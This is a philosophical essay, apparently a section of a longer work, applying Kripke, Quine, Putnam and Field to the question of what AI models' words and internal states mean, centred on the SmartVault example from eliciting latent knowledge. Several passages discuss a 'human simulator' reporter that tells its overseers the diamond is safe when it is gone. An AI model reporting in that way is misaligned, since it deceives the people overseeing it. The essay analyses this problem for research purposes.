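The objections from finitude and error both apply unchanged to a network that has learned to do sums, because it has a finite memory and makes mistakes. The objection from finitude matters less to the owner of the SmartVault. The direct translator and the human simulator agree on every training case, much as addition and quus agree when both numbers are below 57, but their dispositions differ in cases that could actually happen. A reporter that differed from the direct translator only in situations too big to occur in the universe would never mislead anybody. The objection from error is more troublesome. If the reporter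 answers "yes" when the diamond is gone, its disposition to say so doesn't show whether it is translating badly or simulating a human well.

### When people may say that someone means addition

The sceptic finds no fact that makes "plus" mean addition, and concludes that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable", and it may also be self-defeating. So he offers a "sceptical solution" on Wittgenstein's behalf. It accepts that the fact the sceptic asked for doesn't exist, but denies that ordinary talk about meaning needs it.

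We ask when other people are entitled to say that a girl means addition by "plus", instead of what would make it true. A teacher will say it once the girl has answered enough sums correctly, particularly easy ones. The girl can still make mistakes, provided they look like slips in a procedure that the teacher recognises. If she answers 68 + 57 with "5", and can't see what is wrong with that, the teacher will take back the claim. More generally, people may say that someone means green by "green" if her use of the word agrees with theirs often enough.

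A person considered alone has no such check. Whatever seems right to him will be right, which Wittgenstein took to mean that there is no right or wrong here. This is why, on Kripke's reading, a language that only one person could understand is impossible.

The sceptical solution specifies when people may credit one another with meaning addition, but what 68 and 57 add up to is still a matter of arithmetic. To say that 125 is the right answer *because* the community would give it would be to offer another dispositional theory, this time about everybody at once, and it would face the same objections as before. A community can add only so many numbers, and all its members might make the same mistake.

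If Kripke's Wittgenstein is right, the court is entitled to say that the cleaner means diamonds by "diamond" on the grounds that she uses the word as other people do, without finding anything in her head that rules out every rival interpretation. This is close to the objection's second possibility, that the sceptical arguments may be sound but are too weak to stop people learning from one another. Whether it helps with the predictor depends on whether we are entitled to say what a machine means on the same grounds.

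### A machine that fell from the sky

Kripke discussed machines in a long footnote to the book and in a 1984 lecture. In the lecture he gave his own opinions, not Wittgenstein's. He criticised functionalism, the view that mental states, like the states of a computer program, can be defined by what they do and could exist in many kinds of hardware. On this view, someone is a multiplier because her brain runs a program for multiplying.

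Burgess explains the difficulty with a function he calls nultiplication. Let N be a number larger than any a machine will ever be given. Nultiplying two numbers gives their product if both are less than N, and zero otherwise. So none of the machine's answers will show whether it multiplies or nultiplies.

Kripke argues that whether a machine has broken down depends on which program it is supposed to be running. So we can't show that a machine multiplies by saying that it would give the product of larger numbers too if it had enough memory and never broke down. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, illustrates this with a stuck gear. If the machine is supposed to add, the stuck gear is a fault. But under some eccentric program the gear is supposed to stick at that point, and turning freely would be the fault. We can learn from the machine's physics that the gear stuck, but not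 whether that was a malfunction.

We rarely notice this because we know what the designers of our machines intended. If a calculator gives 5 for 68 + 57, we call it faulty because its makers intended it to add. Kripke asks us to imagine a machine that nobody designed and that fell from the sky. We could not appeal to a designer's intentions, and on his view nothing about the machine itself would determine which program it was running.

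Considered as a computer, a brain is in a worse position than a pocket calculator, because it has no designer whose intentions could settle which program it runs. The exception would be if God designed it, but then, as Burgess remarks, God would also have to tell us what he intended. Evolution doesn't settle the question either, according to Feser, because for any program that natural selection might have favoured, another would have served survival just as well.

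Kripke concludes that functionalism is wrong about what multiplying consists in, not that nobody can multiply. People could therefore have something else that machines lack. Feser, who follows Aristotle and Aquinas, believes that grasping an abstract concept is immaterial, so human thought can be definite in a way that no physical process is. If he is right, the cleaner and the predictor are not on a par. But for anyone who doesn't already believe in immaterial thought, Kripke's argument applies equally to brains and computers.

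Edward Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that Kripke did not refute even the view about computers. He argues that the standard definition of physical computation needs only "a very minor and natural elaboration" to escape the criticism without circularity. Roughly, that definition says that a system computes a function if we can pair its physical states with the steps of a program so that the laws of nature take it from each state to the next in the order the program requires.

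A simple adding machine shows why this might be enough. It has identical units, one for each column, and each takes two digits and a carry and outputs a digit and a carry. To do longer sums, we attach more units. A machine that computed quus would need an extra mechanism to check whether either number had reached 57 and, if so, switch the output to 5. An engineer could open the case and look for that mechanism, even if the machine had fallen from the sky and had no designer.

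Kripke could reply that the engineer has chosen which extension to consider. He could ask why we should imagine more units of the same kind rather than units that behave differently after the thousandth column, and why, if one unit sticks, we should treat the others as showing what it ought to have done. These are fair questions about whether the machine *really* adds numbers of every size, but they don't cast doubt on the engineer's findings about how it will behave with the numbers people will give it. Even Burgess allows that "malfunctioning as an adding machine" and "malfunctioning as a quadding machine" may both describe physical properties. He thinks physics leaves out which of the two we should care about, but people who use adding machines usually know which one that is.

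### A network that nobody programmed to add

A trained network differs from both a pocket calculator and an object from the sky. Suppose developers train one to add. They write the training procedure and choose the examples, but they don't write the steps by which the finished network gets from 68 and 57 to 125, and they may not know what those steps are. They still intend it to add, so if it answers 5, they can call that a failure and train it further. Their intentions therefore set a standard for its answers, but not for the steps that produce them.

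In the SmartVault, this would mean that the predictor's forecasts have a standard to meet, since the developers wanted them to match what the camera records. The developers had no intentions about the state inside the predictor that changes when somebody takes the diamond, and may never have known it existed. If only a designer's intentions could give that state a meaning, it wouldn't have one. The same would be true of whatever happens in the cleaner's brain when she sees an empty pedestal, because nobody designed that either.

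The reporter's case is different. Its developers meant it to be a direct translator, so if it answers "yes" when the diamond is gone, they can fairly say that it isn't doing what they built it to do. But it may be a human simulator that works perfectly, rather than a direct translator with a fault. To find out, they would have to examine how it arrives at its answers, as the engineer did with the adding machine.

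Designers may not be the ones who decide what a computer computes. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, extends Kripke's argument to physical computers in general and thinks we may never know exactly what computers are unless someone answers the argument. In a note, he asks which users get to stipulate what a computer computes, if users can do this, and how competent they have to be. He compares this with the question of which speakers of a language decide what its words mean, and leaves both questions open.

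### Whether a machine can belong to the community

That comparison is the important one on the sceptical solution, which bases people's right to say that someone means addition on how she fits in with everyone else. If a machine can't be part of a community that corrects its members, then its answers, unlike the cleaner's words, don't have all the meaning they need.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) contrast a person, whom other speakers go on correcting for as long as she talks to them, with a language model under test, which is checked only against a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". They also give a reason to distrust a good score. The models they examined were almost perfect at sums no longer than those in their training, but their accuracy collapsed as soon as the numbers had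 more digits. Several remedies from the literature changed the length at which this happened, but none prevented it.

Barman and colleagues say that the plus/quus problem predicts this collapse. That seems wrong, because the sceptic's puzzle arises just as much for someone who never makes a mistake. Even if a model added perfectly at every length anyone could test, the sceptic could still suggest that it was computing skaddition. The collapse does show that these models fail the community's ordinary test for addition. If a pupil could add five-digit numbers but wrote nonsense for six-digit ones, a teacher would say that the pupil hadn't learned to add, and she could say the same about the models for the same reason. But if one machine can fail this test, it's hard to see why another couldn't pass it.

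The contrast between a fixed benchmark and an ongoing practice of correction also depends on when we look. A pupil sitting an examination faces a fixed list of questions too, and nobody corrects her until it is over, but her teachers corrected her in earlier lessons and will do so again afterwards. Similarly, developers correct a network throughout its training and can continue when its users complain.

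Wittgenstein's account of how people agree makes the person and the machine look more alike. He thought that an order or a formula never forces anyone to continue in one way, and that people continue in the same way because they have had similar training and live similar lives. If he is right, people have to be brought into agreement, and developers who show a network thousands of examples are trying to do the same thing by cruder means. He also thought that the test of whether people have understood is whether they can go on as others do, not whether a mental process inside them guarantees it.

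Someone who denies that machines follow rules can reply that the resemblance is superficial. A child's upbringing gives her needs, habits and a culture as well as arithmetic, and she relies on all of these when an instruction is vague or silly, whereas the network has only the examples. Alexander Miller, who develops McDowell's view, holds that people can follow rules because they have been trained in a practice of doing so, but he adds that nobody can explain "training" and "practice" here without already talking about meaning. If that's right, we can't infer from engineers' use of the word "training" for gradient descent whether a network has had the right kind.

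Being corrected also involves more than changing afterwards. Claudine Verheggen, drawing on Davidson, argues that having thoughts requires being aware that one could be mistaken, and that this awareness can come only from talking with another person about things in a world they share. A child who says "table" in front of a chair can come to see that she was wrong, and may later point out the same mistake to her little brother. Gradient descent changes a network's numbers without requiring the network to recognise that it made a mistake.

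This would be decisive if Kripke's community checked for such recognition, but it mostly checks answers. Lawson notices that when Kripke argues that meaning must guide us, he writes as "I" and reports a feeling that something in his mind "instructs me what I ought to do in all future cases". When he argues that people must be able to get things wrong, he switches to "we" and "some people". She thinks these are two ways of doing philosophy, one that starts inside a mind and one that starts from what anyone can observe, and that the sceptical solution belongs firmly to the second. If she is right, lacking an inner sense of guidance can't disqualify a machine, because the teacher never asked whether the girl had one.

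Correcting others is a better test, but machines already do something like it. A shopkeeper whose total differs from the calculator's usually rechecks his own figures. He defers to the calculator because it has been reliable and because its makers intended it to add, so perhaps the makers are correcting him, as the author of a dictionary corrects a reader's spelling. That explanation works less well for a network whose developers can't do its task themselves.

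On balance, the sceptical solution seems to admit some machines to the community. Members must agree with the others in enough cases and make mistakes that people can recognise as mistakes, and there is no clear reason why only a living thing could do this. A stricter community would also require its members to know they can be wrong. Whether a machine knows this has to be settled by examining that machine, not by the puzzle about quus.

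Counting a reporter as a member of the community of speakers wouldn't help the SmartVault's owner much, however. A human simulator gives the same answers as people in every case they can check, so people would be entitled to say that it means diamond by "diamond". They might even be right, since a competent English speaker who saw only the video would also call a perfect fake a diamond. A reporter can therefore use the word properly without telling the owner what the predictor has inferred.

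## A language model that answers in English

A language model is more like a human speaker than any other machine is. Developers train it to predict the next piece of a text, and make a chatbot by training it further to hold conversations. ChatGPT already writes English, so its users don't need a translation manual. They read its words homophonically, taking them to mean what they would mean by the same words, as they do with a friend. If this works as well for a model as for a friend, developers might be able to ask a model what it has worked out without building a translator.

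Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, apply Quine's "gavagai" to ChatGPT and argue that taking part in a conversation doesn't show that two speakers share concepts. They give the example of an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. Quine's problem is harder than this one, because anyone can test the classifier with a picture of a wolf on grass, but nobody can present a rabbit without its parts. Rane and colleagues also say that we can assume more about another person's words than about ChatGPT's, because people have similar bodies and experiences. This is a good reason to be more careful with ChatGPT, but Quine would say that another person's words still have no unique translation.

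### Words with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words can refer to things because they come from people whose words do. They start from semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. In one of their examples, a man called Luke reads an article consisting of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, because the proof was Gödel's, but it is all Luke has ever read about Giuseppe Peano. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. His word "Peano" refers to Peano because a chain of speakers connects it to him.

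A model's training text is full of words with histories like this. People often object that a model receives only strings of symbols and can't get from symbols to things. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these histories already connect the symbols to things. If they are right, the model can refer to Peano in the same way as a person who has only read about him.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, thinks this is too quick. Kripke, whose work inspired much of externalism, held that someone who picks up a name must *intend* to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. If he hears "Napoleon" and decides to give his pet aardvark that name, he breaks the chain connecting his use of it to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen say that any such intention would have to be very slight, perhaps no more than an intention to be part of a linguistic community. They have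 no clear argument that models can have this intention, but they see none that models can't.

Ostertag's main objection is that a word's history doesn't settle what it refers to even when people use it. He discusses Putnam's imaginary planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Our word "water" refers to H2O, while the inhabitants' word "water" refers to XYZ. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this by the words' histories, since H2O figures in the history of ours and XYZ in the history of theirs. Ostertag replies that to explain why a word refers to one thing rather than another, we have to cite a difference between the two. The history of our word distinguishes H2O from XYZ but not from oxygen, because wherever people have come across water they have come across oxygen too.

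Deferring to chemists doesn't help much either. A chemist who wants more warm water for a bath will accept ordinary water, but one whose experiment is sensitive to isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the same element) may mean something more specific by "water".

Oxygen raises the same problem here as undetached rabbit parts did for Quine's linguist, and it does so for the cleaner's word "water" as much as for a model's. But oxygen is easier to exclude than rabbit parts, because it can occur without water. Nobody calls the contents of an oxygen cylinder "water", and a model trained on what people write is unlikely to do so. So we can exclude oxygen by considering how speakers use the word as well as where it came from. This goes beyond the simple appeal to history that Ostertag criticises. He claims only that the histories of models' words don't show that models can refer, which leaves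 open whether they can.

### Whether the speaker has to mean it

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions, and that models don't have intentions of the right kind. Suppose Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat, and everyone else can see this, so they assume she is talking about the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she has still said something false, because she meant the animal. If a model prints the same sentence, no intention determines which kind of bat it is about.

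They extend this to words that aren't ambiguous. Any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker to one of them. For example, "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English but only about footwear in Canadian English, so its meaning depends on which English the speaker intends to speak.

The intention doesn't have to be deliberate. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and what she means depends on which of them led her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have anything similar. One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) whatever the word means in the sentence. This is true of the initial vector. But most language models are transformers, networks that then change the vector layer by layer according to the surrounding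 words. By the later layers, "bat" in a sentence about cricket has a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about caves. So a model could have something that plays the same role as Sita's two concepts, and researchers can look for it.

Another of their reasons is that developers train models to predict tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If a model has any beliefs at all, they say, these are about which tokens tend to occur together. But the Othello network was trained only to produce moves, and it still came to track the tiles on the board.

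Even if models lack intentions, having them wouldn't protect people from the sceptics. Sita's concept can settle whether she meant an animal or a cricket bat only if the concept is itself about one of them. Quine would ask what makes it about bats rather than stages of bats, and Kripke's sceptic would ask the same about bats and something that has coincided with bats so far. Hattiangadi and Schoubye take the contents of Sita's concepts for granted, which is reasonable because they aren't trying to answer a general scepticism about meaning. But someone could accept their whole argument and still think that nothing settles what Sita means.

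They also have to explain how people learn from text that means nothing. They say readers pretend a competent speaker wrote it, and so give it an "ersatz meaning". If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it mentions bats, they take "bats" to mean the animals, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and false. In a note, they add that a chatbot's output would not then be testimony, and they leave open how people get knowledge from it.

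On this view, the comparison with the cleaner fails because the court learned from what she said, while a chatbot's words don't say anything. But people can learn from things that don't say anything, as they learn the temperature from a thermometer. The owner of the SmartVault could treat the reporter's "yes" as an instrument reading, as long as it reliably correlates with something in the predictor that is about the diamond.

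### "Lucie is high risk"

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes a case that makes it easier to see the difference between what a machine prints and what its internal states are about. Lucie applies for a mortgage, an AI system that assesses credit prints "Lucie is high risk", and the bank rejects her application. The bank wants the output to mean that Lucie is high risk, because it asked about her risk.

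Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that a language model that answers in English could be using our words to express contents of its own. To show that it isn't, we need a metasemantics, an account of what makes a word or state mean what it means, and philosophers disagree about the right one. Cappelen and Dever consider GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Its sentence "Snow is white" might get its meaning from the conventions of English, or from how Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied much of GPT-3's training text, extracts and stores text from websites. They don't defend the second suggestion, but use it to show that English spelling and grammar don't guarantee English meanings.

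Cappelen and Dever's 2021 book gives a more familiar answer, a version of externalism that doesn't require intentions. Roughly, a system's name for something refers to the main causal source of the information it received under that name in training. For predicates such as "high risk", other facts outside the system could matter. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, summarises the ones they list: people label many past cases "high risk" or "low risk", and an algorithm compares the network's verdicts with those labels and adjusts the network to bring the two closer together.

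Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this gives the wrong results for common names. A model may have only one vector for "Muhammad", and its main causal source may be a famous boxer. The view then implies that whenever the model tells some other Muhammad his credit score, it is talking about the boxer. This is a fair objection to the simplest version of the view, but it is weaker if the relevant state is in the later layers, where the rest of the conversation has influenced it.

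Even if the labels do make "Lucie is high risk" mean that Lucie is high risk, the state behind the output may be about something else. The network may have learned that people from certain postcodes were often labelled "high risk", and be responding only to Lucie's address. The state would then be about where she lives, even though the sentence is about her risk. A bank clerk who was prejudiced against people from her street could say the same sentence for the same reason, and it would still mean that she was high risk.

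Eliciting latent knowledge is mainly about the state behind the answer. If words inherit their reference from the community, then "diamond" in the reporter's answers refers to diamonds, so "The diamond is in the vault" is false when the diamond is gone. But a human simulator's words would inherit the same reference, so knowing what the words refer to doesn't show the owner of the SmartVault what the predictor has concluded. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that outputs have no meaning of their own, the owner can decide what "yes" will stand for, but that decision doesn't give the predictor a state that is about the diamond.

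### Reference from history or from structure

It is harder to see how one of the predictor's states could inherit its reference. People have used the word "diamond" for centuries and taught it to one another, but the predictor's states appeared during training, and nobody has used them to refer to anything. So we need to ask whether anything else could give them content.

Søgaard compares five views of what a language model has and proposes a sixth. He uses "inferential semantics" for how pieces of text relate to each other, which a model needs in order to infer that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle. "Referential semantics" is how words relate to things.

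| View | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Structure | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal organisation resembles that of things in the world |
| History | Yes | Yes, because its words come from people who refer |
| Conversation | Yes | Only for chatbots, which have learned from people's feedback |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes, through both structure and history |

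Mandelkern and Linzen appeal to the history of how words are used. In *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy reply only in terms of inference. Søgaard reports Baggio and Murphy's objection that tokens often don't correspond to words or meaningful parts of words, and so may not be the kind of thing that has a history of use.

Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots refer. Suppose a language model is already so good at conversation that training it as a chatbot changes none of its parameters. The chatbot is then an exact copy of the original model, yet on this view only the chatbot's words refer. If people download and copy both, the internet will contain two sets of identical files, only one of which understands language. Søgaard calls this absurd. An externalist may accept it, however, because identical things can differ in ways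 that depend on their past, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in where it came from.

His argument against relying on history alone seems better. A network may have been trained on the whole internet and learned only that capital letters often follow full stops. All its words have the right history, but it would be odd to credit it with understanding any of them. Or suppose that two networks have learned to complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one by connecting doors with slamming and the other by connecting them with Benny. If we looked only at their training text, we couldn't say that the first understands "door" any better, so we have to look inside the networks to find a difference.

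### Whether separate models come to agree

Researchers have found that separately trained networks often organise their inputs in similar ways internally. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that this similarity was increasing. They found that as vision models and language models got larger, the distances between items in one kind of model became more similar to those in the other. For example, a vision model may place a photograph of a cat close to one of a lynx and far from one of a bus. We can check whether a language model trained only on text places the captions of those photographs in a similar arrangement. Huh and colleagues suggested that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato's ideal reality.

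If two arrangements are similar enough, a program can match them without being told which items correspond. Søgaard describes how this works for languages. Researchers train one model on English text and another on German text, and each model represents words as points in a space. If the two sets of points have nearly the same shape, a program can rotate one onto the other so that "dog" lands near "Hund". Early versions needed a few dozen known pairs, such as the numbers from 1 to 50, to find the rotation. Later versions needed no pairs. They used two networks, one trained to move the English points into the German space and the other trained to distinguish the moved points from real German ones, until the second network could no longer do so. Li and colleagues used similar methods to match language models with vision models and needed very few known pairs. Søgaard also cites *Harnessing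 the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), by Rishi Jha and colleagues, as evidence that language models with different designs have similar geometries.

According to *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), vision and language models converge on a shared representation of meaning that reflects fine distinctions people make. Some recent work had questioned whether the trend continued in newer language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that it had, as long as the captions were clean and informative. But they warn that a network's depth and width can distort the usual scores, and that a vision model and a language model remain much less alike than two models of the same kind.

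*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports the most sceptical findings. It compares language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), using centred kernel alignment to measure how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. A perfect match scores 1. Trained models scored 0.612, while untrained models, whose parameters were still random, scored 0.864. The likeness between trained models was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before a model settles on an answer, and was strongest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed. The paper concludes that the likeness remaining after training comes from shared designs and shared data, and is not evidence of a common model of reality.

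These scores show that likeness alone proves little, since an untrained network has learned nothing about the world, but they don't fully support the conclusion. Two surgeons behave less alike than two newborn babies, even though the surgeons share a great deal of knowledge that no baby has. Similarly, training may remove a likeness that came from the networks' design and add another that comes from what they have learned, and a single score can't distinguish the two. Even if the likeness comes from shared data, it may still partly reflect the world, since photographs of cats resemble one another partly because cats do.

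We can learn more by changing a network's states than by measuring how alike they are. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the change to the model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. Each change is a vector, and together these vectors form what the paper calls the model's J-space. They show which states the model can readily put into words. A single rotation, calculated from some of the words, is mostly enough to turn one model's J-space into another's. The researchers took a word's vector from a model that had only read text, rotated it, and added it to the internal state for one region of an image in a model that describes pictures. The second model then reported a different object in that region only.

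This is better evidence than a similarity score because it shows that corresponding states play corresponding roles. It also connects states to words, which have the history that the predictor's states seemed to lack. However, the lens picks out states by what they make a model say. If a human simulator is looking at a perfect fake diamond, the state that leads it to say "diamond" will be active. The lens also would not pick out a state that doesn't affect what the model says.

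These findings give some support to the claim that people and machines are on a par. Networks organise the world in ways that bear some likeness to one another's and to ours, at least for everyday things that people photograph and describe. Without that likeness, it would have been reasonable to suspect that translation works only between people. But people chose the photographs and wrote the captions, so some of the likeness may come from us. The scores are also averages over many examples. Two models could agree about nearly all of them and still differ in how they treat a diamond and a perfect fake, which is the one comparison the SmartVault's owner cares about.

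### Two maps that match

Putnam showed that we can rearrange what words refer to without changing which sentences are true. Even a perfect match between two networks wouldn't answer his argument. To see why, suppose every state t of a language model corresponds to a state f(t) of a vision model, and let r(s) be what a state s of the vision model represents. The two models agree if each t represents r(f(t)), so that, for example, a language model state that represents cats corresponds to a vision model state that also represents cats.

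Let π be one of Putnam's rearrangements, which sends cats to cherries. Suppose s represents π(r(s)) instead, and t represents π(r(f(t))). Both states now represent cherries. The models still agree about everything, and the distances between their states haven't changed. So we can't tell from the match between the models, however close it is, that their states are about cats and not cherries.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a related objection in 1928. It is almost trivial to say that a set of things has a certain structure, because if there are enough of them we can always find *some* relations that fit. Søgaard replies that this doesn't apply to language models, because the relation is already fixed as the angle between two vectors. He is right about matching one network with another. If we paired the language model's state for cats with the vision model's state for buses, the distances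 wouldn't match. This also makes it harder for a reporter to use a scrambled dictionary without being caught. But fixing the distances between states doesn't determine what the states are about.

To exclude cherries, we also have to fix something in the world. We could require nearby states to represent things that really are alike, which would rule out most rearrangements. This is close to Lewis's proposal about natural properties. Or we could add a causal constraint, since the vision model's state for cats changes when a cat walks in front of the camera. Either might work, and would work for people too, but the reply to Putnam would then rest on the added constraint rather than on the similarity between the networks. Søgaard distinguishes strong reference, to the world itself, from weak reference, to other representations of the world such as images or brain activity, and claims only that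 the evidence supports at least the weak kind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a thought experiment of this sort against language models. They suppose that the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. They think the model would probably end up with exactly the same parameters and print the same sentences. If so, nothing inside the model depends on what the words mean.

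But the text would stay the same only if the new meanings were chosen carefully. If "cat" meant cherry and nothing else changed, people would write "cats grow on trees", and the model would learn something different. If the meanings were coordinated as in Putnam's examples, speakers of English* would say the same sentences as we do in the same situations. A child who grew up among them would hear "There's a cat" whenever a cat came into the room, just as an English-speaking child does, and there is no reason to think that her brain would develop differently.

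## Newtonian mass and jade: human communities with different ontologies

The cleaner and the court divide the world up in nearly the same way, so she can tell them where the diamond was. The SmartVault's owner and the predictor may divide it up differently. But people have also had to understand others whose ontology differed from their own. The history of science contains many examples, because scientists sometimes change their minds about what kinds of things there are, not just about how those things behave. If people can still communicate after such changes, a difference in ontology isn't enough to make a question unanswerable.

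### One word for two quantities

Isaac Newton believed that a body's mass stays the same however fast the body moves, and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, no single quantity fits both descriptions. We have to distinguish a body's rest mass, which doesn't depend on its speed, from its relativistic mass, which does:

relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

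Here v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light.

Suppose a body with a rest mass of 1 kg flies past us at 0.6 of the speed of light. v²/c² is 0.36, the square root of 1 − 0.36 is 0.8, and the relativistic mass is 1/0.8 = 1.25 kg. The body's momentum is its relativistic mass times its velocity, about 225 million kg m/s. Using the rest mass instead gives 180 million, which is a fifth too low. So if Newton's word "mass" meant rest mass, he was wrong that momentum is mass times velocity.

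But somebody travelling alongside the body would say that it isn't moving and its relativistic mass is 1 kg. So if "mass" meant relativistic mass, Newton was right about momentum but wrong to think that mass is the same for all observers, however they are moving.

Hartry Field, in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), argued that there is no fact about whether Newton's word "mass" referred to relativistic mass or rest mass. In Field's view, it partially denoted both. Nothing that Newton or his readers measured could have led them to use the word for one quantity and not the other, because the two differ so little at the speeds they studied. The Earth, for example, travels round the Sun at about 30 km/s, one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, relativistic mass exceeds rest mass by about five millionths of a gram per kilogram.

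Quine had no real example of rival translation manuals, but Newton's "mass" comes close to being one. It is also a more extreme case than "gavagai", because some whole sentences are true on one reading of "mass" and false on the other.

The natural rule for a word like this is to count a sentence as true if it is true on every admissible reading, false if it is false on every admissible reading, and otherwise neither. For "mass", the admissible readings are rest mass and relativistic mass. Some of the things a Newtonian might say then come out as follows:

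| Sentence | As relativistic mass | As rest mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | True | False | Neither |
| Mass is the same in every frame | False | True | Neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is the same in every frame | False | False | False |
| Of two bodies moving at the same speed, the one with more mass has more momentum | True | True | True |
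| The Earth has more mass than the Moon | True | True | True |

The third sentence is the conjunction of the first two, and it is false although neither of them is. So we can say that Newton made a mistake about mass even if nothing determines which of the two sentences contains the mistake.

Most of what Newtonians needed to say is also true on both readings if they don't claim too much precision. One example is "At the speeds of planets, momentum is mass times velocity to within one part in a million." The court could rely on the cleaner's testimony in the same way, but here we can list the acceptable translations and check the sentence under each.

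Some physicists would deny that the two readings are equally good. In *On Relativistic Mass*, Petkov discusses a letter in which Einstein wrote that it is not proper to speak of a moving body's relativistic mass. Petkov also complains that the usual English translation of the letter is misleading. Brown (2007) writes in *On the concept of mass in relativity* that physicists were increasingly using "mass" for rest mass alone, partly because particle physicists do.

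This shows what physicists mean by "mass" now, but not that Newton meant the same. Newtonians also took mass to be a quantity of matter, so that the masses of the parts add up to the mass of the whole. Rest masses don't always add up. If two bodies, each with a rest mass of 1 kg, fly apart in opposite directions at 0.6 times the speed of light, the pair has a rest mass of 2.5 kg, not 2 kg, because the energy of their motion counts towards it. Their relativistic masses do add up, since each is 1.25 kg. So rest mass fits one of Newton's beliefs and relativistic mass fits two others. Counting beliefs is a crude way to choose between them, but the modern preference for rest mass doesn't settle the matter either.

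### Learning a language without translating it

Field's treatment assumes that modern physics has the words to express what Newton might have meant. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, denies this in *Dubbing and Redubbing*. He had often found passages in old scientific texts that seemed to make no sense, and came to think that he was misreading them. Most of the words meant what he expected, but a few related ones didn't. Aristotle's word for motion, for instance, covers every change that has two end points, not just changes of place. Kuhn calls two theories incommensurable if we can't fully translate both into any common language.

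Kuhn thinks there is often no translation at all, and that Quine's arguments for rival translations support this opposite conclusion just as well. He uses "translation" to mean replacing each sentence with one that has the same truth value, as Quine's manuals do.

Kuhn thinks we can still understand Newton, because a speaker of one language can, with enough effort, understand anything people can say in another. The speaker has to learn the other language instead of translating it, which in his view is what Quine's linguist is really doing. She can become fluent in Jungle and still be unable to put everything she hears into English.

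Students learn "mass" in much the same way, from examples rather than a definition, and they learn it together with "force", "weight" and some laws of nature. A teacher might introduce the word through Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and then present the law of gravity as something astronomers discovered by observation. Another might introduce it through the law of gravity and present the second law as the discovery. Students taught in these two ways will agree about the mass of everything they weigh, and will probably never notice a difference.

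Suppose the Moon's orbit doesn't fit the theory. The students who learned "mass" from the second law can consider changing the law of gravity, but to them changing the second law seems to make the word meaningless. The reverse is true for the other students. If both laws have to change, as they did when Einstein replaced Newton's theory, Kuhn thinks "mass" can't keep its old meaning. Physicists still use the word, but its relations to other words have changed, and some of Newton's statements have no equivalent in the new language.

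Someone might object that Kuhn has explained in English what Aristotle meant by "motion", which looks a lot like translating it. He answers that such an explanation teaches the reader a little of Aristotle's language. We can add the old words to our own, but we have to keep them separate, as philosophers do with "grue". Everyone in the conversation also has to know which set is in use.

Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, thinks that Kuhn exaggerates how easily a word's reference changes. He compares identifying what a word refers to with counting the coins in a bag by weighing them. If each coin weighs about 5 grams and the bag's contents weigh 51 grams, there are ten coins, because the number of coins must be whole. If there are only a few things that "mass" could refer to, and they are far apart, two theories can refer to the same one even though at least one of them is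 slightly wrong about it. Newton's theory and Einstein's give the Moon almost exactly the same mass and use it in laws of the same form, so Norton concludes that both refer to the same property of the Moon.

Norton's reply is convincing about the Moon, where Kuhn's view exaggerates a small disagreement. Donald Davidson, who attacked the idea of conceptual schemes, would have gone further than Norton. Yang (2021) also disputes that relativity was the kind of revolution Kuhn describes, and quotes Einstein's remark that the general theory "modified Newton's theory only slightly". But relativity provides two quantities that "mass" could refer to, and they are nearly equal at low speeds. Field's case is therefore more like a bag whose contents weigh 52.5 grams. There are only two reasonable answers, ten coins and eleven, and the weight doesn't favour either. We could open the bag and count the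 coins, but Field thinks there is nothing further to find about what "mass" referred to.

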